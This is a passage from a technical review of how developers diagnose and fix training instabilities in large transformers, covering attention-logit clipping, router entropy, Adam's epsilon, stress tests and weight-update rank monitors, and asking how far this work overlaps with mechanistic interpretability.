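Other developers have since adopted the whole procedure. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another large mixture-of-experts model, describes using QK-Clip to control logit growth under Muon. The threshold is again 100 for the main part of training, but the team raised it to 200 for a later stage with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. This may be because the maximum over many more pairs of tokens tends to be larger even if a head behaves the same. The team could adopt the statistic, the explanation and the remedy together, so it did not need to diagnose the problem itself.

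The team checks and clips only every ten steps to limit the overhead of monitoring. A head reading a 256,000-token text compares each token with itself and all earlier ones, which produces about 33 billion logits. Nearly all developers use FlashAttention, software that computes attention without ever writing out the full table of logits. According to Huang and colleagues, reading the maximum logit then requires either modifying the software or calculating attention a second time, and they consider both unacceptable in a large run. The Kimi and Motif teams evidently found ways to manage the overhead. A team that accepts it presumably does so to prevent expensive failures, not out of curiosity about what the heads do.

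### Routers, outliers and a small constant in LongCat-Flash

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes separate diagnostics for the router, the activations and the optimiser of a mixture-of-experts model. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, trained the model, which has 560 billion parameters, on more than 20 trillion tokens.

The router is trained on two competing objectives. The main one encourages experts to specialise, while a load-balancing objective spreads tokens evenly among them. If the load-balancing objective is too strong, the router's weight vectors for the different experts become alike, and it spreads tokens evenly across the model's hundreds of experts regardless of what the tokens contain.

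The LongCat team watches for this with two numbers. The first is the average cosine similarity between the experts' weight vectors. Huang's team later objected to this measure because it can rise without any change in routing. The second compares the strength of the two pressures:

R = ‖α g_LB‖ / ‖g_LM‖

Here g_LB and g_LM are the gradients of the balancing objective and the language objective with respect to the average routing probabilities, and α is the weight on the balancing objective. The team recommends keeping R below about 0.1. For example, if g_LB had norm 0.5 and g_LM had norm 0.02, α would have to stay below 0.004.

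A router should tell tokens apart, and the team uses this diagnostic to look for signs that it has stopped doing so. This is closer to studying the router's function than recording a maximum logit is. But neither number can be used to tell which tokens go to which experts, so someone could use both without learning what any expert does.

The team also found that a few extremely large activations tend to accompany severe loss spikes. To discourage them, it added a small penalty on the last layer's output:

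L = (λ / T) Σₜ (ln Σᵢ exp|zₜᵢ|)²

The inner sum is over the components of one token's vector, the outer sum is over the T tokens, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The exponential makes the largest component dominate. For a vector of four 1s, the squared term is about 5.7, and changing one component to 50 raises it to about 2,500.

In a small model with poorly chosen settings, the penalty kept the size of the last layer's vectors stable without making the training loss worse. The comparison measured those sizes but not how many spikes the penalty prevented. The team reported only a correlation between large activations and spikes, and did not investigate what the large activations were doing in the network.

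The optimiser diagnostic concerns epsilon, a constant in Adam. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient plus epsilon, which prevents division by a number close to zero. If the gradient's typical size is 0.000001 and epsilon is 0.00001, the update is only about a tenth as large as intended. The LongCat team measured gradient sizes in models with 390,000 to 400 million parameters and found that they shrank as the models grew. The loss got rapidly worse when epsilon was close to the size of the gradients, but reducing it further below that size made almost no difference, so the team set epsilon to 10⁻¹⁶.

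Meituan makes a weaker claim than Moonshot. It reports no *irrecoverable* loss spikes, so the run may have had spikes and recovered from them.

### Making a small model fail on purpose

Stability diagnostics can explain a failure or keep a run within limits. Alibaba's Qwen team also uses them to decide whether a new design is stable enough to train at full size. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes stress tests that hold the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, at several times its best value. Wortsman's team had shown that such a high learning rate reproduces the instabilities of large models in small ones. The Qwen researchers required the new recipe to be at least as stable as the one for Qwen3.5, which had already worked at scale.

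They used a model with 25 billion parameters and recorded the following:

- the number of loss spikes, meaning steps at which the loss was more than 0.1 above its median over a window of 201 steps
- the gradient norm, including how often it passed the threshold above which the software automatically shortens gradients
- the maximum activation in each block

At four times the best learning rate, the old architecture with AdamW had 183 spikes per 10,000 steps and passed the gradient threshold 213 times in 19,932 steps. The new recipe, which included Muon and a "gated residual", had no spikes and never passed the threshold. In a gated residual, the residual stream has four parallel branches, and each block reads them through gates, which are multipliers the model calculates from its input.

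Changing so much at once makes it hard to tell what helped, so the researchers also tested a gate on its own. They kept AdamW, the model structure and the data order the same and trained at three times the best learning rate. Adding the gate cut loss spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps and threshold crossings from 256 to 20. This is the most careful causal evidence in these reports.

In the tests, the Muon runs at twice the best learning rate had a higher median gradient norm and larger maximum activations than the AdamW run, but far fewer loss spikes (0.2 per 10,000 steps against 4.3). Treating higher values of either statistic as a sign of instability would have wrongly ranked the Muon runs as less stable. These statistics seem more useful for comparing runs with the same optimiser.

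Qiu and colleagues suggest that training at a high learning rate requires some way to rescale activations, and that a network without a gate does this by developing a few huge activations, the outliers, which leave it fragile. A gate would make these outliers unnecessary. Their results fit this explanation. The ungated model's outliers grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, and the gated model's outliers at the highest learning rate were smaller than the ungated model's at the lowest.

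The added stability seems to have led to better capability as well. Because training was more stable, the researchers thought they could train more aggressively, and they worked out a new rule for setting the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per update). On a model with 156 billion parameters, the new settings raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 56.4% to 60.6% for the same number of training tokens. Some of this improvement would probably have come anyway, since a new architecture and optimiser usually need new settings. Still, this is a clear example of stability measurements that helped prompt an improvement to a model, as well as helping to prevent a crash.

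The team went on to train the full model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and reports no loss spikes. It did not need QK-Clip.

### What the reports leave out

Technical reports show how teams use diagnostics, and they give formulas and thresholds that other developers can try, as Motif did with QK-Clip. They are much less useful for judging how often diagnostics work, because they accompany models that succeeded. Developers don't publish lists of the times an engineer intervened when the maximum logit rose but the run would have been fine anyway, or of the runs that failed while every diagnostic looked normal.

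The sample is also narrow. Three of the five reports come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights, and the Google paper is more than three years old. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about the abilities and risks of their models but little about how training went. Somebody at one of these companies may have used a circuit to find the cause of a loss spike, but the public record would probably not include it.

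Reports may also present events in a neater order than they happened. The Google paper goes from divergence to large logits to QK normalisation in a few sentences, but QK normalisation already existed. The researchers might have tried it first and examined the logits afterwards, or read about both at the same time. The Qwen team's idea about rescaling came partly from its own earlier papers, so the stress tests may have confirmed what the team already believed. The true order matters more for judging how much the statistic helped researchers find the fixes than for judging whether the fixes work.

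Reports also have limited space, and a team might leave out work on features or circuits because it seemed too specialised. This is less plausible at least for the Qwen team, whose report devotes several pages to what information flows through the model's residual branches.

### How close this comes to reverse engineering

In all the stability work described here, the teams attribute instability to size. Logits, singular values, gradients or activations grow too large, or one pressure overwhelms another. None of the fixes required identifying a feature or a circuit. Kimi K2 could have been a starting point for such research, because QK-Clip picked out about 500 heads. Someone studying circuits would want to know whether those heads had anything in common, for example whether they all attend to the first token of a document or whether some are induction heads. The Kimi team rescaled them without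 investigating this, which was reasonable because the answer would not have changed the rule.

The Qwen team's explanation of outliers goes further because it gives them a function in the network. It predicts that outliers should shrink if something else performs that function, and the experiment with the gate supports this. This is a step towards a mechanism, but it still lacks an intervention on the outliers themselves, such as removing them from a trained model and checking whether the scale of its activations goes wrong in the expected way.

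The most convincing example of reverse engineering in these reports has nothing to do with stability. Qiu and colleagues wanted to know why the gated residual improved the model's predictions. Each of its four branches is a running sum, so they could divide what any block reads into contributions from all the earlier blocks. They calculated the share that block u contributes to the input of block v as

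πᵤᵥ = ‖aᵤ→ᵥ‖ / Σᵤ′ ‖aᵤ′→ᵥ‖

where aᵤ→ᵥ is the part of v's input that came from u, and the sum covers all the blocks before v. They then compared a 20-layer model with an otherwise identical one that had an ordinary residual stream.

Of 780 possible connections, 21 that skipped at least one layer had gained 0.05 or more. One branch mostly preserved what the first layer had written and delivered it to much later attention layers. For instance, the first layer's share of the input to attention in layer 15 rose from 0.020 to 0.138. The other three branches carried information over short distances. All five gated-residual models the team examined had exactly one long-distance branch.

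These are identifiable components with identifiable connections, which is most of what makes a circuit. The analysis does not establish what information the long-distance branch carries or whether removing that branch would make the model worse. By Barez and colleagues' two criteria, the analysis examines the model's internals but does not make a causal claim about them.

Another experiment with the same branches shows why that last step matters. Two of the four branches usually dominated what each block wrote, so the researchers tried to save memory traffic by letting each block read only the two branches with the highest gate values. The loss and benchmark scores hardly changed during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. But after post-training, which prepares the model for its eventual tasks, quality was clearly worse without the smaller branches, and the team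 abandoned the idea.

The teams fixed their training runs without finding out what the affected parts of the model were computing, so the documented stability work is not reverse engineering. It looks much more like control engineering by people who understand the arithmetic of attention very well. Some of it includes proper causal experiments, and the Qwen team's account of outliers could become a mechanistic explanation with more work.

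## What experiments show about how much a statistic reveals

Most training reports describe a single successful run, so readers often can't tell whether a statistic pointed to the cause of a problem or just changed at the same time. Experiments on smaller models are better for telling the two apart, because researchers can let small runs fail, repeat them with one thing changed, or cause the failure themselves and see which statistics change.

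### Attention entropy and the matrices behind it

Zhai and colleagues at Apple first observed that, in a well-tuned vision transformer, the loss oscillated when the attention entropy dipped. When they doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to near zero and training diverged. Low entropy might have destabilised training, the instability might have lowered the entropy, or fast-growing weights might have caused both.

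Their temperature experiment, described earlier, shows that suddenly sharpening every head can destabilise a run during warm-up. Ordinary failures may start differently, since nobody cuts the temperature in an ordinary run. The team therefore also asked what allows the entropy to collapse, and proved a lower limit for a query that attends over n tokens:

H ≥ ln(1 + (n − 1)β) + s √(n(n − 1)) β / (1 + (n − 1)β)

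β = exp(−s √(n / (n − 1)))

Here s is the largest singular value of the head's query-key matrix, multiplied by a number that grows with the size of the token vectors. With four tokens, the entropy can't fall below about 1.23 nats when s is 1. This limit drops to 0.06 at s = 5 and 0.0004 at s = 10, so the entropy of a head whose matrix stretches its inputs strongly can fall almost to zero. The formula gives only a lower limit, so it doesn't predict how far the entropy will fall.

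This suggested controlling the singular values directly. The team's method, spectral reparametrisation, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) W

where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W, and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. If the largest singular value is 8, the method divides the matrix by 8, and training can then change the maximum stretch only through γ. In an idealised analysis of Adam, the team found that updates inflate the largest singular value faster in wider matrices. A single number γ avoids this. The learned γ matters, because a version that fixed the maximum stretch at 1 scored 69.8% on ImageNet, against 81.9% for the full method with similar settings.

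The team then tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up on an image classifier. Seven of the eight runs diverged without the method, but all eight converged with it, even though the team had also removed the normalisation layers that usually help keep training stable. The average accuracy with the method was 81.4%.

The results for translation were more mixed. An existing design for deep networks, with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, failed in two of three runs, and its attention entropy collapsed. None failed once the team added spectral reparametrisation, but translation quality was a little lower than in the one successful run without it (28.0 against 29.2 on BLEU, a standard score). Another design of the same depth failed in all three runs even with the method.

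Controlling singular values often prevents both entropy collapse and training divergence. But the method acts on every linear layer, including the MLPs, so its effect on the weights could explain both improvements even if low entropy doesn't cause divergence. Zhai's team acknowledges that it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

In one set of runs, the statistics helped tell two failures apart. Some vision transformers trained on unlabelled images had very large gradients in the early layers, and others had collapsing attention entropy. Freezing the layer that converts image patches into vectors, an established remedy, protected against the large gradients but not the collapse. Someone who logs both numbers can choose a remedy that suits the failure, even without knowing its cause.

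### Forecasting a failure in a larger model

Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to study the failures of large training runs without doing runs at that scale. They trained language models with up to 4.8 billion parameters at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. QK normalisation prevented two models, about a thousandfold apart in size, from diverging at high learning rates. With it, the researchers could train a model with 1.2 billion parameters even at the highest rate.

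They then tried to predict a training failure. For each learning rate, they plotted the maximum attention logit at step 2,000 against model size and fitted a curve. Every run with a maximum above 10,000 had diverged, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the curve put the next larger model above that value. They trained that model, which had 4.8 billion parameters, and it diverged. Its maximum logit was close to the predicted value.

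This forecast is impressive, but any symptom that grows steadily with model size might have worked as well. The researchers therefore induced large logits in a 10-million-parameter model that would otherwise have trained normally, rescaling its queries and keys to keep the maximum logit near a chosen value. The loss got worse when that value was around 1,000. At 10,000, it was worse than that of a model with no attention or MLP layers, which can only guess the next token from the current one.

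Large logits are therefore enough to ruin learning, whatever made them large. The experiment leaves open why they grow.

Not all failures involve attention logits. In models that already had QK normalisation, Wortsman's team reproduced a different instability, in which the model's scores for possible next tokens became very negative towards the end of training. An engineer who watched only the attention logits would probably have missed it, because the normalisation kept them small. A small penalty on the size of the output scores fixed the problem. The study concentrates on slow divergence, and sudden loss spikes may have other causes.

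The same team found a more complete explanation using a simple gradient statistic. They noticed that typical gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, until they were about as large as Adam's epsilon (10⁻⁸ by default). At that size, epsilon would halve the updates. The team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 with different values of epsilon. Lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

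The researchers could also explain why the gradients shrink. Larger networks and learning rates can produce longer vectors at the final normalisation layer, which divides the gradients by the length of those vectors. The LongCat team later changed epsilon for a similar reason. The diagnosis worked because the researchers knew exactly what the optimiser does with a gradient.

### Working out what a known fault should look like

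Huang and colleagues started from a fault that researchers already understood and asked where in the network it should leave a trace.

The fault occurs when FlashAttention runs in low precision. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced it to rounding errors that are biased in one direction. Each error multiplies a weight update, and these updates are similar, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A minimal change to FlashAttention that reduced the bias stabilised training.

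An engineer who suspects trouble in attention would normally check the maximum logit, but FlashAttention makes this resource-intensive. It calculates the scores in small blocks in the chip's fast memory, uses each block to update the output, and then discards it. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the full table would have about 67 million scores per head, or 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. Attention entropy has the same problem because FlashAttention also discards the attention weights.

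Huang's team therefore looked for evidence in the weights, which engineers can read without touching the attention code. Following Qiu and Yao, they wrote the accumulated error as

e₁R₁ + … + eₙRₙ = nB + O(√n)

Here eⱼ is a rounding error, Rⱼ is the update pattern it multiplies, and B is the average of their product. The random parts of the errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of n, while the sum of the consistent parts grows in proportion to n. Suppose the consistent part of a typical error is a hundredth as large as the random part. After 10,000 errors the two sums are about equal, and after a million the consistent sum is ten times larger.

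This led to a prediction. Since the consistent part points in only a few directions, recent changes to the weights should become concentrated in those directions. To measure this, the team subtracted the weights from 500 steps earlier and calculated the singular values σᵢ of the difference. They turned these into shares and computed an effective rank:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

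Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all of the change is in one direction.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 1 billion. It has 28 layers and 128 experts, six of which process each token. They reduced the precision of two quantities in FlashAttention's backward pass, which calculates gradients, by deleting binary digits from each number. The three settings kept two, one or none of the stored digits after the leading 1, which turns the number 7 into 7, 6 or 4 respectively. Deleting digits can only move a number towards zero, so the errors are biased in that direction.

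With the harshest setting, the loss turned upwards at about step 19,000. By step 15,000, about 4,000 steps earlier, the effective rank of the recent updates had already fallen to 87% of its value in an otherwise identical healthy run. Their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, had fallen to 51%. At that point the loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, was still improving.

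The choice of what to measure mattered a great deal. The two ranks were 97% and 96% of their healthy values when calculated on the whole weight matrices, because the starting weights hide recent changes. The average update norm was 104% of its healthy value, so an engineer who logged only that norm would have had little reason to worry.

The team got a clearer signal from milder faults by measuring changes in the query-key matrix M, which determines the attention scores. If ΔW_Q and ΔW_K are the recent changes in a head's query and key matrices, then

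ΔM = ΔW_Q W_Kᵀ + W_Q ΔW_Kᵀ + ΔW_Q ΔW_Kᵀ

The last term is usually small, so the researchers calculated the effective rank of the first two. In the run that kept one digit, this rank was 25.8% below its healthy value at step 35,000, about 1,000 steps before the loss began to rise. The drop was only 16.6% when they used the changes in the query and key matrices directly. In the run that kept two digits, the corresponding drops were 9.9% and 3.5%.

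These results support the mechanism, but they don't yet provide a reliable warning of faults. Huang's team reports no loss upturn for the run that kept two digits, so it is unclear how large a drop signals a problem. The percentages also come from a comparison with a matching healthy run, which a company training a very large model won't have. Without one, an engineer would have to notice that the effective rank had stopped levelling off and begun to fall, and healthy updates can have a low rank too. The injected fault is also a stress test and may be much harsher than ordinary rounding.

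The monitor also helps locate a fault. At step 15,000 of the harshest run, the effective rank for the query-key matrix was about 13% below the healthy value, but the entropy of the router's choices differed by less than 0.6%. At the two lowest learning rates, changing the strength of load balancing changed router entropy by about 16% and effective rank by less than 2%. An engineer with both curves could therefore tell which part of the model to inspect. She couldn't conclude from them alone that rounding was the problem, because the experiments injected only one kind of attention fault, and other kinds might concentrate the updates in the same way.

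### A similarity score that rises while routing stays the same

For routers, Huang and colleagues began by showing that the LongCat team's similarity score can mislead. Their counterexample adds the same vector to every expert's weights. The table shows it for two experts and a token with the vector (2, 1).

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Cosine similarity | Scores for the token | Routing probabilities |
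|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| After adding (3, 3) to both | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 11 and 10 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

The similarity goes from none to almost complete. The common vector adds the same amount to both scores, here 9, and the softmax ignores anything that all the scores share. For any other token the added amount would be different, but it would still be the same for both experts. Only the gap between two experts' scores affects routing:

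mᵢⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x

The common vector cancels in the subtraction.

Router similarity has some use, because a router whose weight vectors became identical would have a similarity of 1 and would spread tokens evenly. But a high value doesn't prove that this has happened, and models with similar values can route tokens differently. GLM-5.3-Flash and a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Flash have router similarities of 0.16 and 0.18, but their routing entropies are 86% and 49% of the maximum.

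The team recommends instead monitoring this entropy for each token, calculated from the probabilities of all the experts. Each expert's average workload is a poor substitute. If four tokens each give 99% of their weight to a different one of four experts, the workloads are perfectly balanced, but the router is nearly saturated for every token.

The researchers also worked out when the entropy should fall. If training is widening the gap between the top expert and the others, a higher learning rate widens it faster. The variance of each step is proportional to the square of the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, so cutting the batch from 384 sequences to 24 makes it 16 times larger.

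The experiments broadly agreed. Without load balancing, entropy fell earlier and further at higher learning rates. With balancing, entropy recovered in several runs after an initial fall, but not in the run at the highest learning rate, 0.05. At a rate of 0.01, entropy recovered with batches of 384 but ended much lower with batches of 96 or 24.

These runs are weaker evidence about cause than the rounding experiment. A higher learning rate changes how the whole model trains, so it could destabilise the model and concentrate the routing without either effect causing the other. Testing the router's role would require concentrating the routing while leaving everything else unchanged.

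Router entropy varies widely among working models, a weakness the researchers had also criticised in similarity. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash it falls sharply in the deeper layers, and Huang's team could not tell whether this was a stable feature of the design or a side effect of training. A low value alone is therefore not evidence of a fault, although a sudden fall during a run might be.

### A warning threshold taken from finished models

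Teams are more likely to adopt a monitor if it comes with a threshold, but a threshold is only as good as the runs behind it. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, proposes to log how evenly an attention head spreads length over its keys:

μ = L × (largest ‖kⱼ‖²) / (‖k₁‖² + … + ‖k_L‖²)

L is the number of tokens. The ratio is 1 when all the keys have the same length and L when only one key has nonzero length. For example, four keys with lengths 1, 1, 1 and 3 give a ratio of 3. Calculating the ratio takes very little computation once the keys are available.

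Lee measured the ratio in 5,888 heads from 16 trained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The average was 1.5, and 99.8% of heads were at or below 5, so Lee suggests 5 as a warning level. The highest value, 26, came from a head in OPT-350m. The OPT models had documented training problems, but the outlier is weak evidence that these problems raise the ratio, because a larger OPT model stayed below 6.

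Nobody has shown that the ratio rises before a run fails. Lee chose the threshold after looking at finished models and leaves testing it in live training to future work. Finished models can show which values are normal, but the study followed no failing runs, so it can't show whether the alarm would go off in one. About a dozen heads in these working models are above the threshold. At the same rate, about eight of Kimi K2's 3,904 heads would set off the alarm in a healthy run.

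The ratio would also miss some of the failures that worry training teams most. If all four keys in the example became ten times longer, the logits would grow tenfold, but the ratio would still be 3. It may also miss attention that concentrates on a fixed position, which Lee hopes to catch. In a LLaMA head that Lee examined closely, the first token received by far the highest scores, yet that head, like every LLaMA head in the study, was below the threshold.

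### Entropy and gradient norm that looked normal

Training can also become unstable after pre-training, when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied why this sometimes makes a model worse, using a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

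The researchers focused on a mismatch between the program that generates answers quickly and the program that trains the model. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. For each token, the researchers divided the training program's probability by the generating program's. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of this ratio over all the tokens in a training step. It grew during unstable runs, which is odd because it looks like a fixed difference between two pieces of software.

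The researchers suspected that training was accidentally rewarding the mismatch. To test this, they gave extra weight to tokens with a probability below 0.1 in a stable version of the algorithm. Even multiplying their weight by 1.2 made the mismatch grow, and factors of 2 and 3 made it grow faster. The model's performance declined and did not recover.

They then multiplied every token's weight by random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the mismatch did not grow abnormally. As with the rounding errors in FlashAttention, consistent bias caused the problem, while random variation mostly cancelled out.

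Early in the runs with extra weight, the mismatch had risen noticeably, but the gradient norm and token entropy were not clearly abnormal. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. All three became abnormal later, when training collapsed. Token entropy was also hard to interpret because it fell in some failing runs and rose in others.

An engineer who relied on gradient norm and token entropy would therefore have missed the start of the problem. Attention entropy or maximum attention logits might have revealed it, but Dong and colleagues did not report them. They suggest that the mismatch is a more fundamental sign of instability because it appears first, though it might simply be more sensitive. Their interventions are better evidence. A correction that removes some of the bias from the training objective, without making the two programs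 agree, slowed the growth of the mismatch and improved the model's scores.

The earliest warning came from output probabilities, not from anything inside the network, so a team could log them without doing interpretability, even in the broad technical sense.

### When a signal becomes an explanation

A statistic becomes part of a mechanistic explanation only when researchers can work out from the network's calculations why a fault should change it. For example, the effective rank of a weight update is only a warning sign if researchers have just noticed that it tends to drop before crashes, but the same number can be part of an explanation if they have derived its behaviour from a rounding fault. The derivation should lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong, and changing the supposed cause should change the outcome.

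Two papers on FlashAttention together meet this standard. Huang and colleagues derived the concentration of updates from the mechanism that Qiu and Yao had found. They then added biased errors and observed the concentration before the run failed, which shows that the fault can make a run fail. Qiu and Yao reduced the bias in training that was already unstable, and the training became stable, which is evidence that the fault caused real failures.

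The work on epsilon also qualifies, because the researchers traced the shrinking updates to the optimiser's formula and reversed the problem by changing one constant. The work on attention logits comes close, with a successful forecast and a direct intervention, but the reason the logits grow is still partly a hypothesis. The work on attention entropy lacks an intervention that changes only the entropy.

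Even a complete explanation of this kind explains only a training failure. Like the engineer's use of QK normalisation, the work on FlashAttention meets the wording of Barez and colleagues' two criteria but does not explain how the model turns inputs into outputs. Qiu and Yao's fix doesn't depend on anything the model has learned, so it would presumably work just as well in a transformer trained on protein sequences.

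## Whether the two fields share methods and sources

Training engineers can fix a run without knowing what the model computes, but they may still have learned how to examine its internals from people who study features and circuits. If the two groups share methods, the numbers they calculate, the concepts they use and the papers they cite should overlap.

### Plotting activations in 2010

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, studied why deep networks learned so poorly from random starting weights. They ran the same 300 test examples through a network at different times during training and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the activations in each layer.

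In a network with four hidden layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the activations of the last hidden layer fell to almost 0 early in training and stayed there until about the hundredth pass. In a network with five hidden layers, they never recovered. The sensitivity of a sigmoid unit with output a to its input is a(1 − a), which drops from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.01 at a = 0.01. The same expression describes a saturated attention head, and saturation slows learning there in the same way.

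Glorot and Bengio suggested that the last hidden layer saturates because the lower layers at first turn the image into something useless for classification. The output layer would then do better by relying on constants instead, so training would push the last hidden layer's activations towards 0, where sigmoid units saturate.

They also worked out how gradients shrink on their way back through the layers. At the time, researchers commonly drew the starting weights evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n). In a simplified linear model, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by n times the variance of the weights, which is 1/3, so four layers reduce it to 1/81. To keep both activations and gradients at a steady size, Glorot and Bengio proposed

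Var(W) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units on either side of the weights. For layers of 1,000 units, this widens the range of starting weights from ±0.032 to ±0.055. Networks that started this way learned substantially faster.

This work follows the same pattern as the later stability work on transformers, in which researchers log summary numbers, work out why they drift and change the training recipe. The earlier work came ten years before the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public, so training researchers can't have learned this method from circuit research.

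Barez and colleagues trace interpretability, the effort to understand what networks learn, back to the 1980s and earlier. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman found the directions in which the internal states of a small recurrent network varied most, and followed the states along those directions as the network read word by word. Elman needed to know which word produced which state, whereas Glorot and Bengio averaged over their 300 examples. Barez and colleagues' history of the field does not mention Glorot and Bengio's 2010 paper.

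### Summary numbers in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers calculate norms and entropies too. In 2019 Clark and colleagues calculated the average attention entropy of each of the 144 heads in BERT, a language model from Google. Zhai's team later used the same formula to study unstable training. Some heads in the lower layers had high entropy and rarely gave any single word more than about a tenth of their attention. Clark's team concluded that these heads output roughly an average over the whole sentence.

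The study used entropy to sort attention heads by what they do, not to decide whether the model was healthy. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, credits the study with finding heads that track syntactic dependencies. Entropy alone could not have shown this, so the study also had to examine where the heads attended.

The progress measures that Nanda and colleagues developed for grokking in 2023 contain more of an explanation. Their network did modular addition with waves of a few particular frequencies, so they defined two numbers:

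- **Restricted loss** is the network's error when its output keeps only the frequencies that the algorithm uses.
- **Excluded loss** is its error on the training examples when the output loses those frequencies and keeps everything else.

Removing a few frequencies hardly affects a network that has only memorised its examples, but it worsens performance once the network relies on the algorithm. Excluded loss was already rising while the ordinary training and test errors were still flat.

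Nanda's team also tracked the sum of the squared weights, a plain norm that any training team might log. It fell most sharply around the time the network began to generalise. They interpreted this drop as the network discarding memorised answers because training penalised large weights. From the norm alone, they could have concluded only that the weights were shrinking.

The local learning coefficient comes from the geometry of the error surface. Take a trained model and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose error is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly like

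volume ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient, leaving aside a logarithmic correction. A model with two parameters and error x² + y² has a disc-shaped region with area πε, so λ is 1. If the error is x² and y makes no difference, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. A lower value means that more changes to the parameters leave the model's performance almost intact. Researchers use it as a measure of a model's complexity and look for changes that mark a new stage of learning.

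Zhai's explanation of instability depends on the curvature of the error surface, which the local learning coefficient, λ, largely ignores. The errors x² and 100x² both have a λ of ½. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies x by 0.8 for x², so training converges, and by −19 for 100x², so it diverges. λ therefore cannot replace a curvature measurement, even though both describe how the error changes around a trained model.

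### One matrix with two uses

The query-key matrix M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, which Elhage's team described in 2021, is the clearest example of a concept the two fields share. One reason to study the product is that neither matrix has a fixed scale on its own. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K doubles the length of every query but leaves every attention score unchanged.

Huang and colleagues give nearly the same reason for monitoring changes in M. They argue that attention scores depend on the two matrices only through their product, so a monitor that follows each matrix separately can miss changes that cancel or reinforce each other. Their model represents a token with 1,152 numbers, so M has about 1.3 million entries per head. But M has a low rank, meaning that it acts in only a few directions, so they can calculate its exact singular values from a much smaller matrix without constructing M.

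Elhage's team used the matrix to study which tokens a head matches with which. Huang's team measured only the effective rank of the matrix's recent changes, which does not show what the directions mean.

It is hard to say whether the concept passed from one field to the other. The product is visible in the middle of the formula for an attention score, so Huang's team could easily have reached it from the arithmetic.

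### What happens when normalisation is left out

Leaving normalisation out of the equations, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes the residual stream a plain sum, so circuit researchers can divide a model's prediction into separate contributions from each component. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the second component wrote nothing, the result would be (1, 0). The first component writes the same thing in both cases, but its contribution after normalisation changes from 0.6 to 1. Researchers commonly get around this by treating the divisor as a constant.

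QK normalisation causes a bigger problem for them, because it can change which token a head prefers. For example, with a query (1, 0) and two keys, (2, 2) and (1, 0), the dot products are 2 and 1, so an ordinary head prefers the first key. After normalisation, only the angles count. The cosines are 0.71 and 1, so the head prefers the second key. M determines the dot products but not the lengths of the keys, so someone who studied only M would predict the wrong token.

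Huang's argument likewise holds for the attention formula the team wrote down, but not for a model with QK normalisation. Here the stability engineers have changed the attention mechanism that circuit researchers study, so circuit researchers may have more to learn from them than the reverse.

### What a stability paper cites

Huang and colleagues cite 37 works, mostly training reports, studies of instability and papers on mixture-of-experts models. They cite neither Elhage's 2021 paper nor *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

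They come closest to interpretability in one sentence about two papers from 2024, which they credit with relating the geometry of queries and keys to how narrowly attention focuses and to the structure of singular vectors. One of these papers, *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* by Pan and colleagues, would count as interpretability in at least the broad technical sense. But the sentence appears in the related work section, and the monitor itself starts from the rounding errors that Qiu and Yao found in FlashAttention.

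The two fields take their statistics from other disciplines. The sources for the two rank measures include a 2007 signal-processing paper and a 2000 study of gene-expression data. That would be a poor reason to credit genomics for a cheaper training run. A shared formula is similarly weak evidence that training engineers depend on circuit research, because both fields use linear algebra and information theory that are common to many disciplines.

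This is a single reference list, and another team may have read more widely. The fields also share some people, such as Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2010 paper on activations and is a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey of mechanistic interpretability.

### Induction heads as a design test for H3

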